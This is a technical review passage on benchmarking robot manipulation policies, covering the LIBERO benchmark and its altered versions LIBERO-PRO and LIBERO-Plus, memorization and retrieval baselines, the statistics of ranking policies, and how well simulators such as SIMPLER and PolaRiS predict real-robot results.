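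The testers stopped two of the 100 model-task tests for safety, both on the Bimanual-YAM. They ended LingBot-VLA v2's test of putting a cup in a drawer after one trial, and GR00T N1.7's test of taking a bowl out of a microwave after nine. They scored the remaining trials as zeros. GR00T's success rate is 0% for both the microwave task and stacking cups, although it ran all 25 cup-stacking trials without the test being halted. That difference matters to someone deciding whether to let a robot work unattended. The testers could also end any single trial that risked damage to the robot or the objects, and they counted it as an ordinary failure.

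### General-purpose AI models as robot controllers

The general-purpose models in the Open Track were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They had no fine-tuning for the robots and no demonstrations. At each step, the model received the instruction, the current camera images and the joint positions, and output target joint positions. Software checked these targets against the robot's limits and moved the arm to them smoothly. Each trial allowed at most 30 calls to the model.

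In 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a VLA model, the general-purpose model got further 394 times, the VLA model got further 265 times, and they tied 242 times. On average, the general-purpose models were ahead by 5.3 percentage points of progress. Against their VLA opponents, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by 12.1 points, GPT-6 Astra was ahead by 11.0, and Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5. GPT-6 Astra had the highest ability rating of all systems on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the other two types of arm.

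Models without special training in robot control can therefore compete with models built for it, at least on new tasks. But their performance is still low, since the 13% limit applies to them too. They are also slow, with each call taking up to two minutes, and a progress score does not penalize these pauses as PhAIL's measure would. The pauses probably weakened the blinding as well, because an evaluator could guess that a general-purpose model was controlling an arm that kept stopping.

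### What a ranking leaves open

Letting operators choose the tasks makes these tests varied, but the tasks don't represent a defined population. Operators chose tasks that the robot could physically attempt with the objects at hand. If they had chosen only tasks they rated 1 to 4, the overall success rate would have been near 31%, and if they had chosen only the hardest, close to zero. The mix of tasks in a particular home or factory could be easier or harder than theirs. Atreya and colleagues also acknowledge that free choice makes it hard to change one condition at a time.

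A ranking doesn't show how reliable a policy is in absolute terms. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two policies' abilities, so adding the same amount to every ability leaves the predicted outcomes unchanged. A policy that succeeds in 2% of trials will rank first if its competitors succeed in 1%, and it would have the same rank if it succeeded in 99%. RoboColosseum centers its public ratings on 1500 by a convention borrowed from chess, so a rating above 1500 doesn't mean that a robot meets any performance standard.

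The tests also cover only models the testers could obtain. None of the four studies includes π0.7, Helix 2.5 or Gemini Robotics, and companies may have better unreleased versions. The tests do include π0.5, but its developer's home trials used mobile robots and a model trained on data from them, so low scores for a public checkpoint on a Franka arm don't contradict those trials.

Fine-tuning adds another difference, because outsiders may not train a model as well as its developers would. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T in an early attempt, the policy output the same prediction in every situation, and they had to change the settings. PhAIL and RoboColosseum both tested fine-tuned versions of π0.5 and GR00T on the same type of Franka arm. The two models were indistinguishable in PhAIL, but π0.5 succeeded twice as often as GR00T in RoboColosseum. The tasks, training settings and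 version of GR00T all differed between the studies, and any of these could explain the different results.

In RoboArena, each policy runs on its developer's own server, which receives camera images from the test site and sends back actions, so companies could enter unreleased models without sharing them. Outside evaluators could test the same model from a company's announcement on tasks the company has not seen, if the company commits to one fixed version for the whole test.

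## Simulated tests on familiar tasks: LIBERO and its altered versions

Researchers can run far more trials in a simulator than on physical robots, because a computer resets the scene, runs the policy and checks the result. The simulated benchmark they report most often for VLA models is LIBERO. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers gave LIBERO results, according to Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*

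### A benchmark for lifelong learning

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built *LIBERO* to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and loses access to the data for earlier ones. A robot that can fetch juice from a fridge may forget how after learning other tasks, or the old skill may help it learn the new ones. To measure both effects, they created 130 tasks for a simulated arm and recorded 50 demonstrations of each by remote control.

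| Suite | Tasks | What differs from task to task |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | which of two identical bowls goes on the plate, given its location |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | which object goes in the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | what to do with the same objects in the same layout |
| LIBERO-Long | 10 | several things at once, in longer tasks |
| LIBERO-90 | 90 | several things at once, in short tasks meant for pretraining |

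The simulator checks conditions such as "the bowl is on the plate", and a trial succeeds when all of them hold.

VLA developers usually skip the sequence of tasks. They fine-tune a model on the demonstrations for the four ten-task suites, then test it on the same 40 tasks. Each task gets 50 trials from fixed starting states, for 500 trials per suite and 2,000 in all. The instructions, objects, backgrounds and success conditions are the same as in training, and only the starting positions vary slightly. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues found that the target's starting positions span 3 to 5 cm on average in three of the suites. In LIBERO-Object they span less than 2 cm, and in six of its ten tasks the target starts at the same point in all 50 trials. This test therefore measures how well a policy has learned its training tasks, and includes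 almost none of the changes this report uses to define generalization.

### Scores near the ceiling

The best published results that Jiang and colleagues found range from 98.8% on LIBERO-Long to 100% on LIBERO-Object. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) ran nine public models under the standard protocol. π0.5 succeeded in 97.7% of trials, MolmoAct2 in 97.5% and VLA-JEPA in 97.2%. At these success rates, the difference between two policies with 2,000 trials each has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so these results don't show which of the three is best. By the formula for comparing two policies, distinguishing 97% from 98% takes about 3,800 trials per policy, nearly twice the standard number.

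Because the starting states are fixed, developers could compare policies on matched trials, which usually takes fewer trials. But this requires the outcome of every trial, and most papers give only averages. For each claim of a new record, Jiang and colleagues calculated whether the two averages would guarantee a significant difference whatever the unpublished outcomes were. They did for 19.8% of the LIBERO claims, compared with 53.3% for RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchens, and 73.7% for RoboTwin 2.0, which has two-armed tasks in varied scenes. Many of the other LIBERO claims may be true, but the published averages aren't enough to show it. The percentages are higher for the two newer benchmarks partly because fewer models have competed on them, which leaves larger gaps between scores.

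### A high score without language

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a policy needs broad abilities to do well on LIBERO. They built a model with about 90 million parameters, compared with OpenVLA's seven billion. It had no language encoder and no pretraining on robot data. A pretrained image encoder fed a small network that output the movements. The model received a task number instead of an instruction and used it to look up a learned vector for that task.

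| Benchmark | Small model | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN (chains of five tabletop tasks) | 3.1 to 3.9 tasks | 4.5 to 4.8 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 59% to 60% | 96% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SIMPLER (simulated copies of real robot setups) | 0% | 97.9% |

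For SIMPLER, the researchers added a text encoder because its training data has no short, fixed list of instructions.

A policy can therefore score 99% on LIBERO-Spatial without language, robot pretraining or a large network. Other models with such scores may still have broader abilities, since a much more capable policy would score 99% too. Liu and colleagues found an early sign of the problem in 2023, when their policies did no better with an encoded description of the task than with an encoded task number.

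The small model's LIBERO scores come from whichever of several checkpoints did best on the test itself. The final checkpoints scored 0.6 to 4.4 points lower, with 94.8% on LIBERO-Goal and 88.0% on LIBERO-Long. LIBERO has no separate set of trials for choosing a checkpoint, and the gain from picking the best one can exceed the differences between the leading models.

### Reusing recorded movements

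Grachev and colleagues used no trained policy. They stored every second frame of 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, about 137,000 frames in all, along with the movements that followed each one. During a trial, their program compares the current camera images, joint positions, instruction, elapsed time and recent history with the stored frames. It finds the 13 closest matches, each from a different demonstration, and outputs a weighted average of the movements that followed them.

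This method, called nearest-neighbor retrieval, succeeded in 91.7% of trials. When it copied only the single closest match, it still succeeded in 78.6%. π0.5 was six points better than the full version overall and 15 points better on the long tasks, so retrieval doesn't account for everything that the best models do. When the researchers removed the instruction from the comparison, the effect differed greatly by suite:

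| Suite | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.6% | 8.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 81.4% | 72.4% |

All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so without the instruction a policy can only guess which one to do. A perfect score shows only that the policy can tell ten familiar sentences apart. In LIBERO-Object, the scene reveals the task, so a perfect score isn't evidence that the policy follows instructions.

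The trained models also stay close to their training demonstrations. Grachev and colleagues compared the movements of eight VLA models during LIBERO trials with the nearest training examples. Each model's movements were closer to those examples than held-out demonstrations were. Copying would produce this result, but so would learning a sensible average of the demonstrations, because nearly identical scenes require nearly identical movements.

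Jiang and colleagues tested three policies, including π0.5, from new starting states generated with the benchmark's own software. Over 10,000 trials per policy, the success rates changed by less than one percentage point, so the policies have not simply learned the 50 fixed starting states of each task. But the new states also put objects within a few centimeters of their usual places, and Allada and colleagues found that even shifts this small can matter. They wrote a controller that uses no camera and reaches for the target's average position in the task. On one LIBERO-Object task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials. When they spread the target over the 5 × 5 cm area that the task file specifies, it succeeded in 10 of 30, and in all 30 when they gave it the true position. The experiment covers one task and does not show that any trained policy relies on the average position.

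### LIBERO-PRO

Two groups released altered versions of LIBERO in October 2025. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) makes five kinds of change to the 40 tasks and reports that models with success rates above 90% fell to 0%. The table shows averages over the four suites, calculated from the copy of the public leaderboard in *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026).

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
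| Color, texture or size of objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Table and surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Positions (objects trade places) | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Task (another goal) | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0% when objects swapped positions, but both models did about as well as before with recolored objects. After the swap, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, but only 8% of the time on LIBERO-Long.

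LIBERO-PRO also includes a test that moves the target in steps of 7 cm. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 on it, with 200 trials per distance and direction. The model succeeded in every trial with the original positions, 91–92% at 7 cm, about 60% at 14 cm and 7–11% at 28 cm. A fixed movement would have failed at a much shorter distance. Allada and colleagues' controller failed all 20 trials when they shifted its grasp by 4 cm. π0.5 must therefore use its cameras to correct its aim, but only over a limited distance. It never succeeded at 35 cm, but half of those trials were impossible for any policy, mostly because the target was out of reach or the basket was no longer on the table.

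The result for changed tasks has a more serious problem. LIBERO-PRO creates a new task by rewriting the goal and the instruction inside the task file, but the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. With the usual test program, a policy still receives the old instruction, and the simulator counts following that instruction as a failure. For the same reason, the policy may never receive the new wording in the wording test.

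Singh and Kanjilal cite a re-evaluation of π0.5 posted in a discussion on the project's code page. The success rate on changed tasks was 0.04 with the instruction from the file's name and 0.26 with the instruction from inside the file, ranging from 0.10 on LIBERO-Object to 0.53 on LIBERO-Spatial. The success rate with new wording stayed at 0.96. Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat these runs, and they could not determine which instruction the models on the leaderboard had received. The correction halves their own model's lead over π0.5 on changed tasks, so they had no incentive to exaggerate the problem. The near-zero scores for changed tasks are therefore unreliable as evidence that models ignore instructions. The problem does not affect the position test, because the old instruction is still correct there.

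### LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models while altering seven factors one at a time. The table gives success rates for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method. The last column gives the average drop across all ten models, in percentage points.

| Factor | Size of the change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
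| None | – | 97% | 94% | – |
| Camera | up to twice as far away, moved 15–75° around the scene, or turned by 2–10° | 60% | 16% | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | joint positions shifted by a magnitude of 0.1 to 0.5 | 37% | 7% | 60 |
| Image noise | blur and similar distortions | 77% | 79% | 40 |
| Layout | extra objects, or the target moved and turned | 77% | 70% | 30 |
| Lighting | color, direction, highlights and shadows | 86% | 80% | 30 |
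| Instruction | longer, indirect or chatty wording | 82% | 61% | 25 |
| Background | new textures for walls and surfaces | 92% | 79% | 23 |

Moving the camera 75° around the scene changes the image a lot, although Fei and colleagues call the changes that cause the largest drops modest. Some of the sensitivity to camera changes comes from the hardware. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of trials with changed camera views when it also had a wrist camera, while a version without one succeeded in 17%. When the researchers combined changes in pairs, success rates fell further than the results for single changes would predict.

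The small effect of new wording did not reflect good language understanding. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in a familiar scene and changed the goal to match, success rates dropped nearly to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

The published benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. A policy attempts each task once, and the overall score is the average over all of them (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *RoboSeed*). Factors with more variants therefore carry more weight in the overall score.

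Newer models do much better than most of the original ten. On a subset of 420 altered tasks, with 60 per factor, Grachev and colleagues measured 85.5% for π0.5, 82.6% for MolmoAct2 and 80.2% for GR00T N1.7. Among other recent models, X-VLA scored 64.5%, though it succeeded in 94.5% of standard trials, and SmolVLA scored 27.9%. With 420 trials, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so second and third place could easily be reversed.

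Varied training data also helps. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with changes like those in the test. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its score with changed starting poses was still only 30.3%. These gains show that models can learn to handle such changes, but this model had already seen similar changes in training.

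### Does failing an altered test mean the policy memorized?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their results that the models memorized movements and layouts. A failure supports this conclusion only if the altered task is a fair test, meaning the robot can still physically do it and the policy has the information it needs.

| Change | Is the task still fair? | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Target moved within reach | yes | the policy did not adapt its movement to the new position |
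| New goal with the new instruction | yes | the policy did not follow the instruction, or could not make the movement |
| New goal with the old instruction | no | nothing, because a policy that obeys will fail |
| Target out of reach | no | nothing |
| Target missing, or gibberish as the instruction | there is no correct action | nothing, though the robot's movements can reveal what it relies on |
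| Camera moved | yes, but all demonstrations had the same view | the policy depends on the camera position used in training |

When the target object was missing, Zhou and colleagues saw the robot reach for its usual spot and close its gripper on air. Given a gibberish instruction, the robot carried out the original task. Neither behavior counts as a failed task, but both suggest that the policy was relying on the familiar scene.

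Even on a fair task, a policy can fail for reasons other than memorization. Grachev and colleagues' retrieval method uses only memorized movements, yet it scored 82.4% on the altered tasks, 9.3 points below its standard score. This was the smallest drop of any policy they tested, and X-VLA dropped by 30 points. The size of the drop doesn't measure memorization, because if it did, retrieval should have dropped the most. Retrieval did well because most LIBERO-Plus changes alter the picture but leave the right movement almost the same, so a program that still finds the right recording can reuse it. LIBERO-Plus therefore mainly tests whether perception survives a change, and a good score is weak evidence that a policy can produce new movements.

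Recording where the robot goes when it fails is a more direct test for memorization. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed in trials with six VLA models on LIBERO-Object tasks. When the requested object had traded places with another, five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the object's old location. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. It is accurate to say that these models memorized the object's location on these tasks.

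The researchers then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model still went to the location from the scene's original task. The three models of the π0 family mostly went to where the requested object had stood in the training scenes for that object's task. They responded to the instruction, but by going to a remembered location rather than to the object in front of the camera.

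π0.5 could in fact locate the moved object. Inside the network, the attention from the object's name shifted to its new position in the image. Zhang and colleagues blocked different connections to see whether this information affected the movement. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. When they blocked the route from the instruction through the image to the movement, this fell to 0. When they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the movement, it rose to 64. They then strengthened the influence of the first route and removed that of the second, without any retraining. The model's success rate with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. It had memorized locations and could also see where things were, and the memorized location usually won.

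Much of this probably comes from the demonstrations, in which each object stands in almost the same place 50 times. Singh and Kanjilal moved and rotated the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations to generate about 133,000 new ones. They used this data to train a model that has a separate object detector and about a fifteenth as many parameters as π0.5. It succeeded in 59% of trials in which objects had traded places, compared with 21% for π0.5. This confirms that a policy can do many of these tasks from the camera images alone. The experiment doesn't show how much the training and the detector each contributed, because both changed together. The detector also recognizes only LIBERO's objects.

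Altered tests are easiest to interpret when the changes stay within the range of the training data. In CALVIN's demonstrations the blocks start in many positions, but the standard test always uses the same ones. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five, and two other policies also got worse. The new positions were no less familiar than the standard ones, so the drop came from policies or settings that had become specialized to the test, not from weak generalization to unfamiliar positions.

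At the other extreme, some tests use entirely new tasks. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an average zero-shot score of 22.3% for 12 models on a new simulated benchmark. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a published LIBERO score of 99.1%, scored 8.0%. This low score shows that LIBERO results don't carry over, but it doesn't show why. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing a single object or phrase can also change the spatial reasoning and movement a task requires.

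### What LIBERO is still useful for

Jiang and colleagues consider LIBERO and similar benchmarks suitable for everyday development, such as finding bugs and comparing a model with its earlier versions. A low score can be more informative than a high one. If a new model reaches only 60% after fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of each task, something is probably wrong with its training or its connection to the simulator, since a simple lookup of recorded movements reaches 92%. Grachev and colleagues recommend reporting a retrieval score next to every VLA result, which would show readers how much of a benchmark can be solved by reusing demonstrations.

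The demonstrations are also public, so outsiders can test for memorization in ways they can't when a company keeps its data private. They can search for the nearest training example, retrain the model without some of the demonstrations, or move one object and see where the gripper goes.

LIBERO can also still serve its original purpose of testing how well policies learn tasks one after another. Scores near 99% come from policies that learned a suite's tasks together or had a separate model for each, so they don't measure forgetting. Liu and colleagues trained policies on the tasks in sequence. Their main measure averages success over the whole sequence, and the two best methods scored at most 0.63 on LIBERO-Spatial and 0.34 on LIBERO-Long.

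## Simulations built to predict real-world results

Unlike LIBERO, a simulated proxy is meant for policies trained on real-robot data. Researchers run the policy in a simulated copy of a real robot's workspace and use its scores to predict how it will perform on the real robot. If the predictions are accurate, a developer can compare twenty checkpoints in simulation overnight and test only the best two on the real robot.

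A simulation may be used to predict which of several policies is best, how often a policy will succeed, or how often it will break something or injure someone. Most studies mainly test whether the simulation ranks policies correctly. A simulation can rank policies well and still give the wrong success rates or miss a dangerous behavior.

### How SIMPLER copies a real setup

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for Google's mobile robot and the WidowX, a small tabletop arm. They wanted the simulation to be just realistic enough that policies that do better on the real robot also do better in the simulator, so they did not try to replicate the weight, friction and surface of every object exactly.

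A good policy can fail in a simulator because the simulated arm responds to commands differently from the real one, or because the simulated images look different from real ones. To correct the arm's response, Li and colleagues replayed the commands from recorded demonstrations in the simulator and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the real gripper's path. They then used a search program to adjust the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to reduce this error. The simulated robot had missed a Coke can when replaying a successful real grasp, but it picked the can up after the adjustment.

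To make simulated images resemble real ones, visual matching uses a frame from a real trial as the background, with the real robot and loose objects erased in an image editor. It also projects photographed textures onto the simulated objects and adjusts the simulated arm's colors. In a test with drawers, partial matching did not improve the ranking of policies, perhaps because a scene that mixes real and artificial surfaces looks inconsistent.

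Variant aggregation is an alternative to matching the real scene. It averages a policy's results over simulations that differ in background, lighting, table texture and number of distracting objects.

### Two measures of agreement

Let R_i be the success rate of policy i on the real robot and S_i its success rate in the simulator. The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely these pairs follow a straight line:

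r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √(Σ(R_i − R̄)² × Σ(S_i − S̄)²),

where R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies. The coefficient is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It can be 1 even if every simulated success rate is half the real one.

A developer who wants to choose a policy cares more about the order, so Li and colleagues added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). A rank violation occurs when the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, and its size is the difference between their real success rates. The MMRV takes the largest violation that involves each policy and averages these over the N policies:

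MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| × 1[(S_i < S_j) ≠ (R_i < R_j)].

The last factor is 1 if the real and simulated orders of the two policies differ and 0 if they agree. Here are three invented policies in two invented simulators:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 40% |

Simulator X ranks A and B in the wrong order, and their real success rates are 10 points apart. The largest violations are 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.07. Simulator Y ranks B and C in the wrong order, and they are 40 points apart, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.40 + 0.40)/3 = 0.27. Each simulator gets one pair wrong, but a developer relying on Y could choose a policy whose real success rate is 40 points lower than the alternative's, compared with 10 points lower for X. The Pearson correlations are 0.91 for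 X and 0.19 for Y.

The MMRV can't exceed the difference in real success rate between the best and worst policies. If all the real success rates lie between 5% and 15%, the MMRV will be at most 0.10, even when the simulator's ranking is completely backward.

### What six policies can establish

On the Google robot, Li and colleagues compared six policies: three RT-1 checkpoints from different points in training, two related models (RT-1-X and RT-2-X), and Octo-Base. They planned 216 real trials per policy: 75 for picking up a Coke can, 60 for moving one object near another, 54 for opening or closing drawers, and 27 for putting an apple in a drawer.

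Over the first three of these tasks, visual matching averaged a correlation of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.06, compared with 0.78 and 0.14 for variant aggregation. The researchers also ranked the policies by their error in predicting recorded movements, the kind of measure Figure used in its experiment with different amounts of human video. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.38.

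The results for the Coke can show where the high correlation comes from:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator, visual matching |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of the way through training | 92% | 71% |
| RT-2-X | 91% | 79% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85% | 86% |
| RT-1-X | 76% | 57% |
| Octo-Base | 29% | 17% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13% | 3% |

The correlation for this task is 0.98, mostly because four policies are good and two are poor. Among the four good ones, it is 0.62, and the simulator reverses the real order of the top three. The MMRV is only 0.03 because the real success rates of those three are within seven points of one another. With 75 trials each, chance could easily produce differences that small, so the real order is uncertain. The experiment is good evidence that SIMPLER can distinguish a strong policy from a weak one, but not that it can choose between two strong ones.

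Six policies also leave the correlation itself uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval for r across N policies has the ends tanh(artanh r ± 1.96/√(N − 3)). For r = 0.9, this gives:

| Number of policies | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The formula treats the policies as a random sample, which is a generous assumption because three of the six are checkpoints of the same model. On the WidowX, Li and colleagues tested only three policies. The simulator ranked them correctly on three of four tasks, but a random ranking of three policies has a one in six chance of being correct on each task.

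A prediction that Li and colleagues made before running the real trials is more convincing. In the simulator, Octo-Base's success rate with the Coke can ranged from 0% to 29% depending on the color and texture of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X's ranged only from 51% to 65%. When they covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to 0%, which was within the range seen in simulation. RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%, a drop of 24 percentage points, compared with a range of 14 points in simulation.

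### Rebuilding a scene from video

SIMPLER uses a fixed photograph as the background, so it works only with cameras that don't move, but most current VLA models also use a camera on the robot's wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang et al., 2025) solves this by rebuilding the whole scene in three dimensions. A person films the scene for two to five minutes. Gaussian splatting then represents it as many small colored disks and adjusts their positions, directions, colors and opacity until the rendered images match the video. The computer can then render the scene from any viewpoint, including a moving wrist camera's. It also derives solid surfaces from the disks so that a physics simulator can calculate contacts. A separate model generates the movable objects from photographs. A new scene typically takes less than an hour, including less than 20 minutes of human work.

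Jain and colleagues tested four VLA models (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and a model built on PaliGemma) in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy in each. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, which compares policies on real robots at multiple sites. LIBERO scores predicted real performance much less well. After fine-tuning on LIBERO's demonstrations, nearly all the models succeeded in 90% to 95% of its trials, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

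These results depend on an extra training step. When Jain and colleagues tested the original models in the rebuilt scenes, the correlation with real-world results was too low to rank the models accurately. A further experiment, which combined real movements with simulated images, suggested that the main cause was small visual differences, such as missing shadows. They therefore fine-tuned each model briefly on its original data mixed with about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Fine-tuning for too long lowered the correlation again. Because the simulator tests a slightly altered copy of each model, a developer has to trust that the alteration affects all models about equally.

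### Weaker agreement in later comparisons

*RoboLab* builds its scenes from a library of objects instead of copying real places. Its developers at NVIDIA tested five models on 120 tasks, and π0.5 did best, with a success rate of 28%. They did not run these tasks on a real robot, but they had RoboArena ratings for four of the models. Both tests ranked the four in the same order, with a Pearson correlation of 0.68. Two random rankings of four models would match one time in 24. Jain and colleagues had also compared essentially the same four models with RoboArena, so the two studies are not independent evidence that simulators can rank other models.

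*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests three simulators against the same real results. The researchers used five models (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of GR00T) and nine tabletop tasks, and ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. They calculated the correlation separately for each kind of change to the tasks:

| What changed | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
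|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Layout | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Objects (unseen ones) | 0.88 | 0.81 | – |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

SIMPLER's average correlation of 0.40 is far below the 0.92 in its developers' study, which used different policies, tasks and robots. A correlation measured on one set of policies and tasks may therefore not hold for another. Some of the disagreement may also come from noise in the real trials, since the researchers ran only five per policy, task and kind of change. Over nine tasks, that makes 45 trials for each policy and kind of change, which gives each real success rate a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

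The simulators also differ in which changes reduce success the most. On the real robot, unseen objects had the largest effect, followed by layout changes. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena, layout changes reduced success far more than unseen objects did. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might collect demonstrations with new layouts when the robot needed training on new objects.

As in the experiments with rebuilt scenes, light fine-tuning in the simulator improved the agreement, raising REALM's average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. About ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20 demonstrations, the models' sensitivity to the different changes matched the real robot less well than without fine-tuning. Because the researchers compared these amounts using the same five models and real trials, the advantage of using about ten may be partly luck.

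*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) checked a simulated benchmark of 28 tasks against a real robot using only one type of policy, ACT, a smaller imitation-learning model with no pretraining on web data. The real-world tests consisted of 20 trials for each of five tasks under seven conditions. Across the 35 combinations, real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.70 (R² = 0.49). Some of this agreement may be because certain tasks are hard both in the simulator and on the robot.

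To isolate the effect of each change, Morgan and colleagues divided every success rate by the rate for the unchanged task. The simulated and real values then differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. One of the seven conditions removed the instruction. This made almost no difference to ACT in the simulator, probably because ACT doesn't use instructions. π0.5 lost most of its success without the instruction, so a check with ACT is weak evidence about how well the simulator predicts a VLA model's response to language. The study also can't test whether the benchmark ranks policies correctly, because it ran only one policy on the robot.

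### Generated video as a simulator

A video model can simulate a scene from a picture, without the three-dimensional model of every object that a physics simulator needs. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) fine-tunes Google DeepMind's Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings. The fine-tuned model takes the current camera images and a sequence of planned arm positions, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy responds to the generated images with new movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. A person then judges whether the task succeeded.

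The team compared eight checkpoints of its own robot model on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the checkpoints accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The team then used an image editor to add colored cloths, distracting toys, or new objects to handle, and built the same scenes on real tables. For the best checkpoint, predicted and real success rates across four kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. New objects lowered success the most and distracting toys the least, as the video model had predicted.

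The generated videos also suggested why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana. But the video model was least useful for choosing between policies when the objects were new, because all five checkpoints in that test did poorly and differed little.

These results cover one company's video model and checkpoints of one robot model, in eight-second trials. Jain and colleagues tried Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, with their four policies. It often generated impossible events when the gripper touched an object, and its rankings of the policies had an MMRV of 0.22.

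### From rankings to success rates

In SIMPLER's three main tasks on the Google robot, the simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 14 percentage points, even with visual matching. Octo-Base moved an object to the right place in 35% of real trials and 4% of simulated ones. Li and colleagues found statistically significant differences for eight of the 24 combinations of policy and task. The errors vary from policy to policy, so subtracting a constant would not correct them. In the Coke can task, the error was less than one point for the fully trained RT-1 and 21 points for an earlier checkpoint.

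Real trials can correct such errors. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents a method called SureSim, in which testers draw a large number of settings (an object and its starting position, for example), simulate all of them, and run a random few on the robot as well. If n settings have both a real score Y and a simulated score f, and N more have only a simulated score, the estimate of the policy's real average is

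μ̂ = (1/(n + N)) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i).

The first sum covers all the settings, and the second covers only those with both scores. Suppose a robot succeeds in 35 of 50 real trials, or 70%, and in 30 of the 50 matching simulations, or 60%. Over 2,000 simulated settings, including those 50, it succeeds 55% of the time. The simulator is 10 points too low on the matched settings, so the estimate is 55% + 10 points = 65%. This is lower than the 70% from the real trials alone because the 50 matched settings seem easier than average in simulation.

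When N is very large, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the second sum. The variance of the estimate is then about Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for the real trials alone. If real and simulated scores vary equally and have a correlation of c, then

Var(Y − f) = 2(1 − c) × Var(Y).

At c = 0.7, the variance is 60% of what it would be without the simulator. At c = 0.5, the simulator does not change the variance. At c = 0, the simulator is uninformative, and including its results doubles the variance.

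This correlation is calculated from a single policy's outcomes in individual settings, whereas SIMPLER's is calculated from the average outcomes of different policies. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still not predict the settings in which a given policy will fail.

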